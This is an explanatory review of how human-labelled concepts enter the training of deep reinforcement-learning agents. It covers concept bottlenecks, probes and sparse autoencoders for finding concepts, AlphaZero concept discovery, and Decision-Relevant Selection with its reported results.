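# Training deep reinforcement-learning agents with concepts labelled by human experts

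## How concept labels enter an agent's training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions, and a person who inspects the network sees only numbers. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to make such agents easier to understand and correct by using concepts, which are properties of a situation that people can name, such as "the door is open". People who know the task label examples of each concept, and the agent trains on those labels as well as on reward.

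### Reinforcement learning in a room with a locked door

DoorKey, a small grid world from the MiniGrid family, illustrates the basic terms. A wall with a locked door splits a room in two, and the agent has to pick up a key, open the door and walk to a green square on the far side. According to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent gets no reward for picking up the key or opening the door, and reaching the square gives a reward of 1 − 0.9·t/t_max, where t is the number of steps the agent took and t_max the number allowed. An agent that needs a tenth of the allowed steps receives 0.91, and one that arrives on the last step receives 0.1.

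The state is everything that matters about the room at one moment: where the agent stands, which way it faces, where the key is, whether the door is open. The actions are moves such as turning, stepping forward and picking something up. A policy, written π, is the rule that maps each state to an action. Rewards that come later count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The value of a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy, which Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) define in the standard way in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*:

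$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here r_0 is the reward for the first action the agent takes from state s, r_1 the reward for the next, and so on, and 𝔼 is the average over the runs that π can produce. Q^π(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a and then follows π. Picking up the key earns no reward, but it leads to a state of higher value for an agent that can use the key, because the green square is now fewer steps away. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest value. In DoorKey, learning is slow at first because every run scores zero until the agent happens to pick up the key, open the door and reach the green square in that order.

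For a tiny grid, one could write the policy as a table and read it line by line. A deep agent instead uses a network that takes an image of the room and outputs a probability for each action. Suppose the agent stands at the locked door, key in hand, and turns away. The network may have failed to detect the key, detected it but still assigned a higher probability to the wrong action, or responded to some detail of the wall that happened to line up with the door during training. The score alone doesn't reveal which of these happened. Importance maps highlight the pixels that most affected a decision, but Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) object in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that these maps show where the network was sensitive but not why.

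There is some evidence that people can judge what a model relies on better from concepts than from pixels. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment in which 50 online workers judged whether an image classifier relied on the object in a picture or on its text caption. With importance maps, 52% answered correctly, which is about chance, but with scores for named concepts they were almost always right. The experiment tested two classifiers and no agent, so it only makes the approach plausible for reinforcement learning.

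### What a concept label is

Formally, a concept is usually a function that takes a state and returns 1 or 0. For example, "the door is open" returns 1 for every state with an open door, wherever the agent is. A concept label is the value an annotator assigns to the concept for one state or stretch of behaviour.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a concept. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, require a concept to come from human knowledge of the domain, relate to the goal and apply across many situations. In chess, "king safety" qualifies but "Knight in A4" does not, because a square by itself has no relation to checkmate. This standard suits explanations but is too strict for an agent that has to act on its concepts. "Carrying the key" and "door open" both meet it, yet a policy that received only those two values could not tell whether to turn left or right to find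 the key. Raman and colleagues also accept simple facts about position, such as whether a paddle is on one side of the screen, and this looser definition is more useful for training. Das and colleagues also note that some concepts need more than one frame to identify, which applies to training too. "Bend arm" describes a robot's motion over several frames, as "going back for the key" would describe an agent's in DoorKey.

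Concept labels are easy to confuse with other information people give agents. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines several types of this information, and the table compares them with a concept label.

| Input | What the person supplies | In DoorKey |
|---|---|---|
| Concept label | A concept's value in one state | "The door is open here" |
| Rating | A score for a stretch of behaviour, say 1 to 10 | "This run gets a 6" |
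| Comparison | Which of two stretches is better | "This run was better than that one" |
| Demonstration | An example of good behaviour | A person steers to key, door and square |
| Correction | An improved version of what the agent did | The same run without the detour |
| Description | A reward value for a set of features | "Being near an open door is worth 0.5" |

A concept label doesn't indicate how well the agent is doing. The label "door open" applies both in a run that ends on the green square and in one where the agent unlocks the door and then goes elsewhere, so an agent can't learn what to do from labels alone. A rating does measure performance, but a 3 out of 10 doesn't show whether the agent missed the key or ignored it. Descriptions are the closest to concept labels, but they also assign a value to the feature.

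Concept labels can enter an agent's training through a reward model or by other routes. Most research on human feedback assumes that everything a person contributes becomes reward. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), which surveys 141 papers, describes a framework in which an interface collects a person's input and translates it into a signal for a reward model.

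### From x-rays to robots

The method comes from image classification. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a classifier into a concept predictor g, which turns an image x into values for a fixed list of concepts, and a second part f, which computes the answer from those values alone, so that the output is f(g(x)). For knee x-rays, g predicted ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, that radiologists had already assessed, and f graded the severity of arthritis. For bird photographs, g predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and f identified which of 200 species the bird belonged to. If a radiologist sees that g has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, they can overwrite that value, and f recomputes the grade.

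Koh and colleagues trace the bottleneck idea to 2009 systems for recognising faces and animals, which ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. Their paper added evidence that this gap had mostly closed. On x-rays, their best bottleneck models had a grading error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On photographs of birds, the standard network was still more accurate. It misidentified 17.5% of them, while the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% and the other versions about 24%.

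When a simple linear model was used to predict the bird attributes from the internal activity of a standard network trained without concept labels, it got 9.3% of the values wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. This is a fairly strong argument for using labels during training, because a network that never saw them may have no internal representation that closely matches an expert's concept.

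Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to reinforcement learning in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the 2022 Conference on Robot Learning. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. Their agents played a team game of tag, first in simulation and then on small wheeled robots, and had to predict concepts such as "an opponent is within tagging range" before choosing an action. Around the same time, Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues built agents whose actions depended on a set of human-understandable concepts, and reported in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* that these agents performed as well as ordinary policies.

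Concept labelling works differently in reinforcement learning. Koh and colleagues could use majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, but a door can open halfway through an agent's run, so someone has to label individual states. The agent also produces its own data. If it never finds the key early in training, there will be no images of an open door to label. A concept's usefulness also depends on what the agent can do before and after using it. Raman and colleagues note that knowing the door's location helps in MiniGrid only if the agent can get the key first.

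### The training loop

In full, the method is a loop. For DoorKey it would go like this:

1. Train an agent on reward until its behaviour is worth examining.
2. Collect states from its runs and draw up candidate concepts, either from an expert's list or from patterns in the network's activity.
3. Have experts name the candidates, discard those that nobody can name, and label a sample of states ("carrying the key": yes; "door open": no).
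4. Feed the labels back and train again.
5. Test the agent in rooms it has not met. Count how often it reaches the square, and separately how often its concept values are wrong.
6. Revise the list and repeat. If the agent keeps bumping into a door that is unlocked but shut, then "door unlocked" and "door open" probably need to be separate concepts.

According to Raman and colleagues, practitioners currently start from a policy they can't interpret, choose some concepts, train a version that uses them, evaluate it and adjust which concepts they use. The researchers call this process costly and point out that it guarantees nothing about performance.

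Published experiments often run only part of the loop. Zabounidis and colleagues, for instance, trained with concepts from the start, and their "expert" is a function that returns the correct concept values for any observation. A simulator can readily supply such a function, but a person with only a few hours to label observations cannot. "Expert knowledge" in a paper in this field may therefore not mean labels from a person.

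### Where the labels act

Labels can change the network, the reward, or the list of things the agent may use.

Designers change the network by adding a layer whose units represent the concepts and a penalty for predicting them wrongly. In a strict bottleneck, the action selector f receives only the output of this layer, so the DoorKey agent can respond to the key only through concept values such as "carrying the key". A weaker design keeps the penalty but predicts the concepts as a side task and computes the action separately. Koh and colleagues explain that, in the classification case, overwriting a predicted concept in this design has no effect on the output, because no later layer uses it.

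Designers can change the reward by giving the agent extra reward when chosen concepts hold. This is a form of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to the task's own. In DoorKey, a small bonus when "carrying the key" first becomes true would break the long run of zero rewards. Delfosse and colleagues add a weighted sum of concept values to a game's score, and an expert sets the weights. Das and colleagues train a model to match states with explanations made of concepts, and the agent receives an extra reward when the model finds a meaningful match. Training an agent this way may not make its network any easier to interpret.

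Direct editing is the bluntest of these tools. Delfosse and colleagues let an expert delete objects, their properties, relations between them, or even available actions before the agent trains. They used this in the video game Pong to stop an agent from relying on its opponent's paddle. In DoorKey, an expert might delete the colour of the walls. The expert judges the concept as a whole ("this should never matter"), which takes a minute, whereas labelling state by state can take days. The agent must already make its decisions through named concepts, since otherwise there is nothing to delete.

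Overwriting a concept value while the agent runs is separate from training. This intervention can correct one decision, but it does not change the network's weights, so the agent can make the same mistake on the next step.

### Experts first, or the agent first

In most work so far, experts listed the concepts before the agent was trained. *CDE* (2025), a method for guiding exploration, criticises earlier methods for needing pre-defined concepts, which may differ from one environment to the next. For example, a list written for DoorKey is of little use in Pong.

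The other approach looks for patterns inside a trained agent and asks afterwards what they mean. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained agents to play Go on a 7×7 board, sorted their internal activity into 64 clusters, and then trained new policies that received only the number of the current cluster. Swapping the cluster number changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials, so the clusters mattered to play. But they had only labels such as C16 and C47, and no human had said what they represented. They are learned concepts in the sense that they recur and drive behaviour, but an expert can use them only once somebody finds names that fit.

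In *Concept-Modulated Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rapid Generalization*, Ketz and Pilly (2022) clustered the parts of the image that most affected a simulated driver's actions. They fed the clusters into a learned model of the road, on which the driver then practised. After looking at samples, they described one cluster as normal driving and another as crossing the centre line. The driver got better at avoiding a stationary car ahead, a failure they had targeted, but its general driving showed no clear improvement. Because the training used no expert labels, a gain of this kind isn't evidence that such labels help. A fair test would compare expert labels with unnamed clusters.

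Much of the confusion between the two approaches comes from conflating who supplies the concepts with when they are introduced. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, separate these questions for image models. The distinction matters in mixed cases. For example, an expert can define "door open", collect pictures with the door open and shut, and then search a trained network's activity for a direction that separates them. The expert defines the concept before the search, but it plays no part in training the network.

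### Control and transparency as claims to test

Advocates expect two benefits. The first is transparency, meaning that a person can read the concept values to see how the agent represented its situation when it acted. In an example from *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), two agents collide, and their concept values may reveal which one had a wrong estimate of its teammate's position. The second is control, meaning that an expert can change a concept and thereby change the agent's behaviour in a way that is predictable from the concept's name.

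Neither follows from the architecture alone. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined bottleneck image classifiers and found that their concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) repeats a related warning from earlier work that when both halves of such a model train together, a concept's value can carry information about the answer beyond whether the concept is present. In DoorKey, a person would read both 0.90 and 0.95 as "open", but the action selector could use the difference to choose which way to turn. Even if the concept values carry no extra information, f still needs explaining, and it is often a neural network too. Delfosse and colleagues convert theirs into a decision tree for this reason.

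It is easier to check whether a concept controls the agent's behaviour. If someone sets "door open" to 1 while the door is shut, an agent that uses the concept as named should walk into the door. The door stays shut because, as Koh and colleagues stress, an intervention changes the model's estimate and not the world. They add that interventions mean little when concept error is high. Zabounidis and colleagues also expected interventions to be weaker when a policy receives extra unlabelled information alongside its concepts, but left a full study of that to later work.

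## Finding candidate concepts and choosing which to keep

Someone has to list the concepts before labelling can begin. For DoorKey, an expert could write the list from memory in a few minutes. In a harder task, the expert may leave out something the agent relies on, so researchers also look inside trained agents for patterns that recur and affect behaviour. They group similar situations, search the network's activity for a concept they already have in mind, or break that activity into parts and try to name each part. These methods usually yield more candidates than an agent needs, and many have no good name.

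### Grouping similar situations

Ketz and Pilly found the image patches that influenced their simulated driver's actions by disturbing each part of a frame and measuring how much those actions changed. They kept only the pixels with unusually large effects, joined neighbouring ones into patches, and dropped patches that covered less than 1% of the image. An encoder turned each remaining patch into a short list of numbers, and k-means, a standard algorithm, used these lists to group similar patches into ten clusters. The driver's learned model of the road then received one number per cluster for every frame, from 1 for the cluster that resembled the frame most to 0 for the one that resembled it least.

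The patches were selected because they affected the driver's actions, but the algorithm grouped them by appearance, so two similar-looking patches can share a cluster even if the driver brakes for one and speeds up for the other. The number of clusters was also a rough choice, and Ketz and Pilly say they had not explored its effect well. Too few clusters would mix different concepts, so an expert would have to name some clusters "X or Y", while too many would split one concept across several clusters.

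Clusters can also cover stretches of behaviour, which suits concepts like "bend arm" that no single frame shows. *InfoCon* (Liu, Luo and Yang, 2024) trained a network to split robot demonstrations into segments and give each segment one of a small set of codes. A good code had to help predict how the scene would look at the end of the segment, separate moments inside the segment from those outside it, and help predict the next action. On four simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg, policies that used these segments performed about as well as those that used human-annotated ones. So unnamed segments may be enough if performance is the only aim, and the stronger reason to name them is to let people read and correct the agent.

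### Searching for a concept the expert already has

To search the DoorKey agent's network for "the door is open", an expert can record the activity z of one layer in states with the door open and shut, and fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, that predicts the concept from that activity. The version that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used for yes-or-no concepts amounts to:

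$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(\sigma(w\cdot z_j+b)-c_j\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Here c_j is 1 if the concept holds in example j and 0 otherwise, w contains one weight for each number in the layer, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The term with λ penalises large weights, so the probe tends to use only a few of the layer's numbers. Fitting changes w and b but not the agent.

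The weights w define a direction in the layer's activity, and moving along it makes the probe's answer more strongly "yes". Yeh and colleagues describe a closely related direction, the concept activation vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary that best separates positive from negative examples.

AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that learned chess only by playing against itself, so any human concept in its network arose without human examples. McGrath and colleagues probed it for parts of the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and for 116 other concepts that they wrote as small programs, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained each probe on roughly 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games. Programs computed the labels, so this took no expert time, but few fields outside chess have such programs ready.

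A probe can score well on a concept that is easy to compute from the raw board, whatever the agent has learned, so they also fitted probes to the input and to an untrained copy of the network. As a further control, they fitted probes to random labels, and these scored zero everywhere. Many of the human concepts passed these controls. Their scores were often low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, the scores mostly levelled off by the tenth of its twenty main blocks.

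A good score still doesn't show that the agent uses the concept. For example, probes could recover Stockfish's "imbalance" term, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side, from early layers of AlphaZero but not from the last shared layer, so the later computation apparently dropped it. The term also had almost no weight in a formula that predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of positions. The TCAV score, which Yeh and colleagues explain for classifiers, is slightly better evidence of use. It is the share of examples in which a small push along the concept's direction raises a given output, and it counts only if it clearly differs from the scores of random directions. For DoorKey, one could measure how often a push towards "door open" raises the probability of stepping forward.

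Human concepts also seem to fit the later layers of strong chess networks less well. Past 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's count of material became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers, and its measure of threats first grew more and then less correlated with AlphaZero's activity. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a different chess network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. Guessing would achieve 50% on a yes-or-no concept that holds in half the examples. An expert who only probes for familiar concepts may therefore miss much of what happens just before the agent picks a move.

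### Breaking activity into features

Sparse autoencoders don't need a concept to look for. Single units in a network rarely have a meaning that anyone can name, because the network represents more quantities than it has units and each unit ends up mixing several of them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity h as a longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero. Leaving out a scaling factor, the version in Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, is:

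$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i z_i u_i$$

The weights W_enc and the constants b_enc turn the activity into feature values, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Each feature i has its own direction u_i. Adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value z_i, and a constant b_dec should give back something close to the original activity. Training minimises

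$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

where the squared term is the reconstruction error and the sum penalises active features. A larger λ leaves fewer of them switched on.

Ahmed and colleagues give a toy example, with invented values, of a robot that has to pick up a bowl. At one moment, its six features have these values: "arm approaching the bowl" (0.8), "gripper near the bowl" (0), "gripper closing next" (1.2), "bowl grasped" (0), "bowl lifted" (0) and "arm going down next" (0.5). Someone who trusts the names can see that the policy is about to close the gripper even though it does not represent the gripper as being near the bowl. Experts hope to get short, readable lists like this one from such features, instead of thousands of unexplained numbers.

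*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on a task where the researchers knew what a good agent had to represent. In their version of the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent sees nine coloured shapes and must put each into one of four buckets. One of two secret rules decides which shape belongs in which bucket, and each shape has a different bucket under each rule. Circles, for example, go into bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent is never told the rule, only whether each move was accepted. A sensible player tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other if the move is rejected, making half a mistake per board on average.

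The agent was a small transformer, a type of neural network that reads sequences. It first imitated moves from a script, then trained by reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues froze it, recorded its internal activity at each decision, and trained the autoencoder on the recordings. They compared the autoencoder's features with eight concepts: the four shapes and the four buckets the agent could choose. For each concept, they kept the features for which the concept held at least 80% of the time when the feature was active. They then counted how often at least one of these features was active when the concept held.

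| Concepts | Share of cases the features covered | How often the concept held when any chosen feature was active |
|---|---|---|
| Shape the agent chose | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Bucket the agent chose | 100% | 51.3% |

The perfect coverage for buckets is weaker evidence than it looks. Features that are each 80% precise can form a much less precise group. If five features fire on the same 80 correct decisions and each adds 20 different false alarms, the group is right in only 80 of 180 cases, or 44%. The choice of bucket is also part of the agent's action. Tan and colleagues trained the autoencoder with an added term that rewarded features for reproducing the agent's action scores, so the features could be expected to contain the bucket.

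One individual feature was active at the start of a game when the agent put a circle into bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. This is consistent with the agent testing one of the rules. An expert listing concepts about shapes and buckets might not have included "testing a rule". Another feature was active when the agent put squares into bucket 2, which was always correct. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to this game, which has two closely related rules, and their evidence on how the agent played is example games rather than counts.

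### Finding a name and testing it

Usually, a person looks at the examples in which a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common. Tan and colleagues, for instance, showed the four boards with the highest activity and a summary of the top 64 decisions. For the circle feature, the boards alone might suggest the name "circle", but the summary shows that these moves come early and fail half the time.

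The examples that activate a feature most strongly can make it look more consistent than it is. Ahmed and colleagues point out that strong activity occurs on a few similar frames, while weak activity occurs on many kinds of frames. Suppose the top twenty DoorKey clips all show the agent facing an open door with the key in hand. The feature could stand for "door open", "carrying the key", "facing the door" or "about to step forward", and twenty more clips like these would not show which. To tell these meanings apart, the expert should see the feature's value for near misses, such as an open door behind the agent's back, or the agent facing a shut door with the key. The expert should also see some examples of moderate activity.

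A proposed name is a prediction about new states, so it can be tested by measuring precision and coverage. Precision is the share of the feature's active states in which the concept holds. Coverage, which the literature calls recall, is the share of the concept's states in which the feature is active. For example, a test might use 2,000 new DoorKey states, 600 of them with the door open. If the feature is active in 200 states and the door is open in 190 of those, precision is 95% but coverage is only 32%. An agent that relied on this feature to detect open doors would miss about two thirds of the states in which the door is open. A narrower name, such as "facing an open door", might fit better.

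Ahmed and colleagues turned this into a fixed procedure. They listed the possible names before examining any activity. They gave a feature a name only if precision, coverage and the number of active cases all reached set minimums, and if several names qualified, they chose the one with the highest coverage. Each name included the level at which the feature counted as active. They then tested the name on recordings not used to choose it, and required the active cases to come from several recordings so that one unusual run couldn't determine the result. Most names are tested less strictly than this, but the procedure can find only concepts on the prepared list, so a feature like "testing a rule" would stay unnamed unless somebody had thought to include it.

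Researchers disagree about how many features survive such tests. Ahmed and colleagues report that, in an earlier study of robot policies, Swann and colleagues classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 for a policy called OpenVLA. The rest were active only in a narrow set of recordings or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the set-up, in which the autoencoder received one average per camera frame and a person named features from the episodes that activated them. With an autoencoder that processed each part of the frame separately, they found named features that stayed precise from new starting positions and on a new task. They found none among single units or random directions in the same policy. They also forced some features to high values to see if the robot moved as expected from the feature's name, since a well-fitting name doesn't prove that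 the policy uses the feature.

Language models can do some of this work. In one automated test, a model names a feature from examples and a second model uses the name to predict where else the feature will be active. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this test five times on an autoencoder for a language model, and the scores barely varied (mean 0.839, standard deviation 0.004). However, the test could not reliably distinguish autoencoders with slightly different settings. Chanin also could not check it against known answers, because the artificial features that would supply them have no meaning in words. The paper notes that recent work has questioned whether sparse autoencoders match supervised methods. An expert who already knows the concept is probably better off with a probe, and an autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

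Even a concept with a simple name may need a different definition for each task. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) show this in *GRAIL* for "left of" in three Atari games. In *Kangaroo*, the player must be to the left of the ladder and on the same platform. In *Seaquest*, the diver's height does not matter, and in *Skiing*, the reference point is the middle of the gap between two flags. Their system starts from a language model's general definition and lets the agent adjust it during training. If the agent is kept too close to the general definition, it scores lower, but if it is given too much freedom, the concept can lose its meaning. In *Skiing*, the learned "left" covered a diagonal area above each flag, because a skier moving downhill has to steer in advance. An annotator who took "left" literally would label some of those states differently from the agent.

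### Chess concepts without a name

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero compares possible continuations before it moves, so for each position they took the line of play it preferred and several lines it rated lower. They then looked for a direction with as few non-zero components as possible, along which the network's activity was higher throughout the preferred line than in the rejected ones. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the comparison. This required no human labels, because AlphaZero's preferences separated the positive examples from the negative ones.

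Most of the directions were not useful, so they filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, then trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on others. A concept counted as teachable if the earlier version improved more than it did after training on random positions, and this test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described these concepts at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

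Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles built on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
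| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. This is encouraging but thin evidence. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and mention that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to rule this out, as the random positions did for the weaker version of AlphaZero.

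Nobody found good names for these concepts. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and continue attacking the king, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this move as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. They also measured how these concepts relate to familiar ones. One new concept was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which gives some idea of its content but doesn't define it.

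This is awkward for a method that depends on labels. In principle, experts could label a concept they can't name if they agree on which positions contain it. The study can't show whether they would agree, because each grandmaster worked on different concepts. Discarding every pattern without a name is simpler, but in a system that plays better than its experts, those patterns may contribute to some of its best moves.

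### Which concepts deserve a place

Das and colleagues say a concept should be grounded in human knowledge, related to the goal and general. These criteria can serve as a first filter. "Higher Q-value" is not grounded in human knowledge because it describes the agent's calculations, and an expert would have to translate it into something like "capturing a queen". A description of every piece on the board is not general because it applies to only one position, unlike "checkmate", which can arise in many.

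AlphaZero's new concepts affect the outcome and recur across positions, but they fail the requirement of human grounding almost by design. Das and colleagues also admit that their definition leaves out moves whose benefit comes later, such as a pawn move that prepares a capture two moves ahead. This is a large gap in reinforcement learning, where an agent often must act now for a later reward.

Rating concepts one at a time would also miss those that are worthless alone but essential together. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score for a whole set of concepts. It takes the model's gain in accuracy over guessing when it has only the concept scores, and divides that by the full model's gain over guessing. If guessing gives 50%, the full model 90% and the concepts alone 70%, the score is 0.5. In one of their examples, the answer depends on whether an odd number of switches is on. The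 score is 1 with all the switches as concepts, but drops to 0 if even one is missing.

### Decision-Relevant Selection

Raman and colleagues propose a way to choose the whole set of concepts at once. A policy that acts only on concepts has to treat two states alike if they have the same concept values. This does harm only when the states call for different behaviour. Their method, Decision-Relevant Selection, looks for a small set of concepts that distinguishes the states that most need to be treated differently.

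They measure the need with the Q-distance, the largest difference that any single action makes between two states:

$$D(s,s')=\max_a\,\lvert Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)\rvert$$

The abstraction error ε of a set of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the set fails to separate. Earlier theory on merging similar states then limits how much an agent can lose by seeing only the concepts. For every state s,

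$$V^{*}(s)-V_{c}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where V* is the value under the best possible policy and V_c the value under the best policy that acts on the concepts.

A four-state example from their paper shows how this works. The states 1 to 4 form a ring. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it earns 1 for each step that it begins in state 1 or 3 and nothing in 2 or 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in state 1 or 3 forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From state 2 or 4, the best plan is to move next door, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The average over the four states is 9.5. The Q-values follow from these:

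| State | Q(stay) | Q(left) and Q(right) | "Is even" | "Is divisible by 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 | no | no |
| 2 | 8.1 | 9 | yes | no |
| 3 | 10 | 9.1 | no | yes |
| 4 | 8.1 | 9 | yes | no |

Suppose the agent can keep only one of the two concepts. "Is even" merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The merged states have identical Q-values, so ε is 0 and the agent loses nothing. The agent stays when the number is odd, moves when it is even, and averages 9.5.

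"Is divisible by 3" singles out state 3 and merges the other three. The largest Q-distance among them is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9, between staying in state 1 and staying in state 2 or 4. The agent must take the same action in all three, so its best policy is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3. If it moves right, state 2 is still worth 9, but state 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 instead of 10, and state 4 is worth 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 instead of 9. The average over the four states is (9.1 + 9 + 10 + 8.19)/4, or about 9.1.

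The example also shows how loose the bound is. For "is divisible by 3", it allows a loss of up to 2 × 1.9/0.01 = 380, although no state in the problem has a value above 10 and the actual loss is at most 0.9. To guarantee a loss below 1, ε would have to be under 0.005, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the requirement is a hundred times stricter. Raman and colleagues say that a tighter bound is difficult to obtain. The existing bound supports preferring a smaller ε, but practitioners can't use it to predict how well the finished agent will perform.

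The method starts by training an ordinary agent and collecting states from its runs, along with estimates of their Q-values. States that agree on every candidate concept count as one. An optimisation program then picks at most k concepts to minimise the total Q-distance over all pairs of states that those concepts don't distinguish. The chosen concepts must also separate at least a set share of the pairs of states in which the original agent takes different actions (75% in the main experiments). The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It stays manageable here because an agent's runs visit only a small fraction of the possible combinations of concepts.

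Raman and colleagues prove that one version of this program finds the set with the smallest possible ε. If the Q-values are off by at most δ, the resulting ε is at most 4δ above the best. But the proof assumes a setting of 0% for pairs with different actions, while the experiments used 75%. The experiments also dropped a constraint that forced the program to separate the most distant pairs first. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the version they tested, which is supported by its experimental results instead.

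A second version, DRS-log, allows for errors in the concept predictor. If a predictor is right 95% of the time and its errors are random, two states that differ in a concept will get different predictions in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. At 85% accuracy, this falls to 74.5%. DRS-log takes these probabilities into account and may choose several concepts that separate the same important pair of states, in case the predictor gets one of them wrong.

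### Results in five environments

Raman and colleagues kept a quarter of the candidate concepts in each environment and compared their selection method with three simpler ones: choosing at random, choosing the concepts that vary most, and greedily adding whichever concept best explains the remaining differences in Q-values. The percentages show how much more reward their method achieved than the best of these three.

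| Environment | Task | With correct concept values | With learned concept predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart | 159% better | At least 58% better |
| MiniGrid | Get the key and open the door | 28% better | Optimal |
| Boxing | Atari boxing match | 5% better | Optimal |
| Pong | Atari table tennis | Performs poorly | Optimal |
| Glucose | Choose insulin doses | 44% better | Not run separately |

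The glucose task has no separate result for learned predictors because they were 100% accurate. The task uses a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, although Raman and colleagues describe it as a real-world healthcare environment. Every five simulated minutes, the agent picks an insulin dose based on six quantities, such as blood sugar and recent carbohydrates, and it loses reward when blood sugar gets too high or too low. The result shows that the method can handle a medical simulation, but it is not evidence about treating people.

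The oddest result is in Pong, where the method did worse than simpler choices when the concept values were correct, but was among the best when the predictors were imperfect. Raman and colleagues suggest that its concepts are better able to make use of uncertainty, which might explain the good result but not the bad one. The bad result may arise because the method uses the Q-values of the original agent, which sees the whole screen. The concepts that matter most to that agent need not be the best for an agent that sees only a quarter of the listed concepts. The experiments don't test this explanation.

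Even with well-chosen concepts, performance also depended on how many there were and how accurately they were predicted. In CartPole, reward on a scale from 0 to 100 could not exceed 38 with only two concepts, or 43 with predictors that were 85% accurate, but it reached 77 with three concepts and 95% accuracy. In MiniGrid, more accurate predictors mainly sped up training, while more concepts improved the agent's final performance. Well-chosen concepts also made corrections during a run more effective.

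None of the five comparisons includes a list chosen by an expert. The only test against human choice used the bird photographs from the work on image classifiers, where researchers had earlier picked 112 of the 312 attributes by hand. Decision-Relevant Selection chose the same 112, and with 80 attributes it came within 0.6% of the manual list's accuracy. But taking the attributes that vary most also gave the same 112, so this test doesn't show any benefit from looking at decisions.

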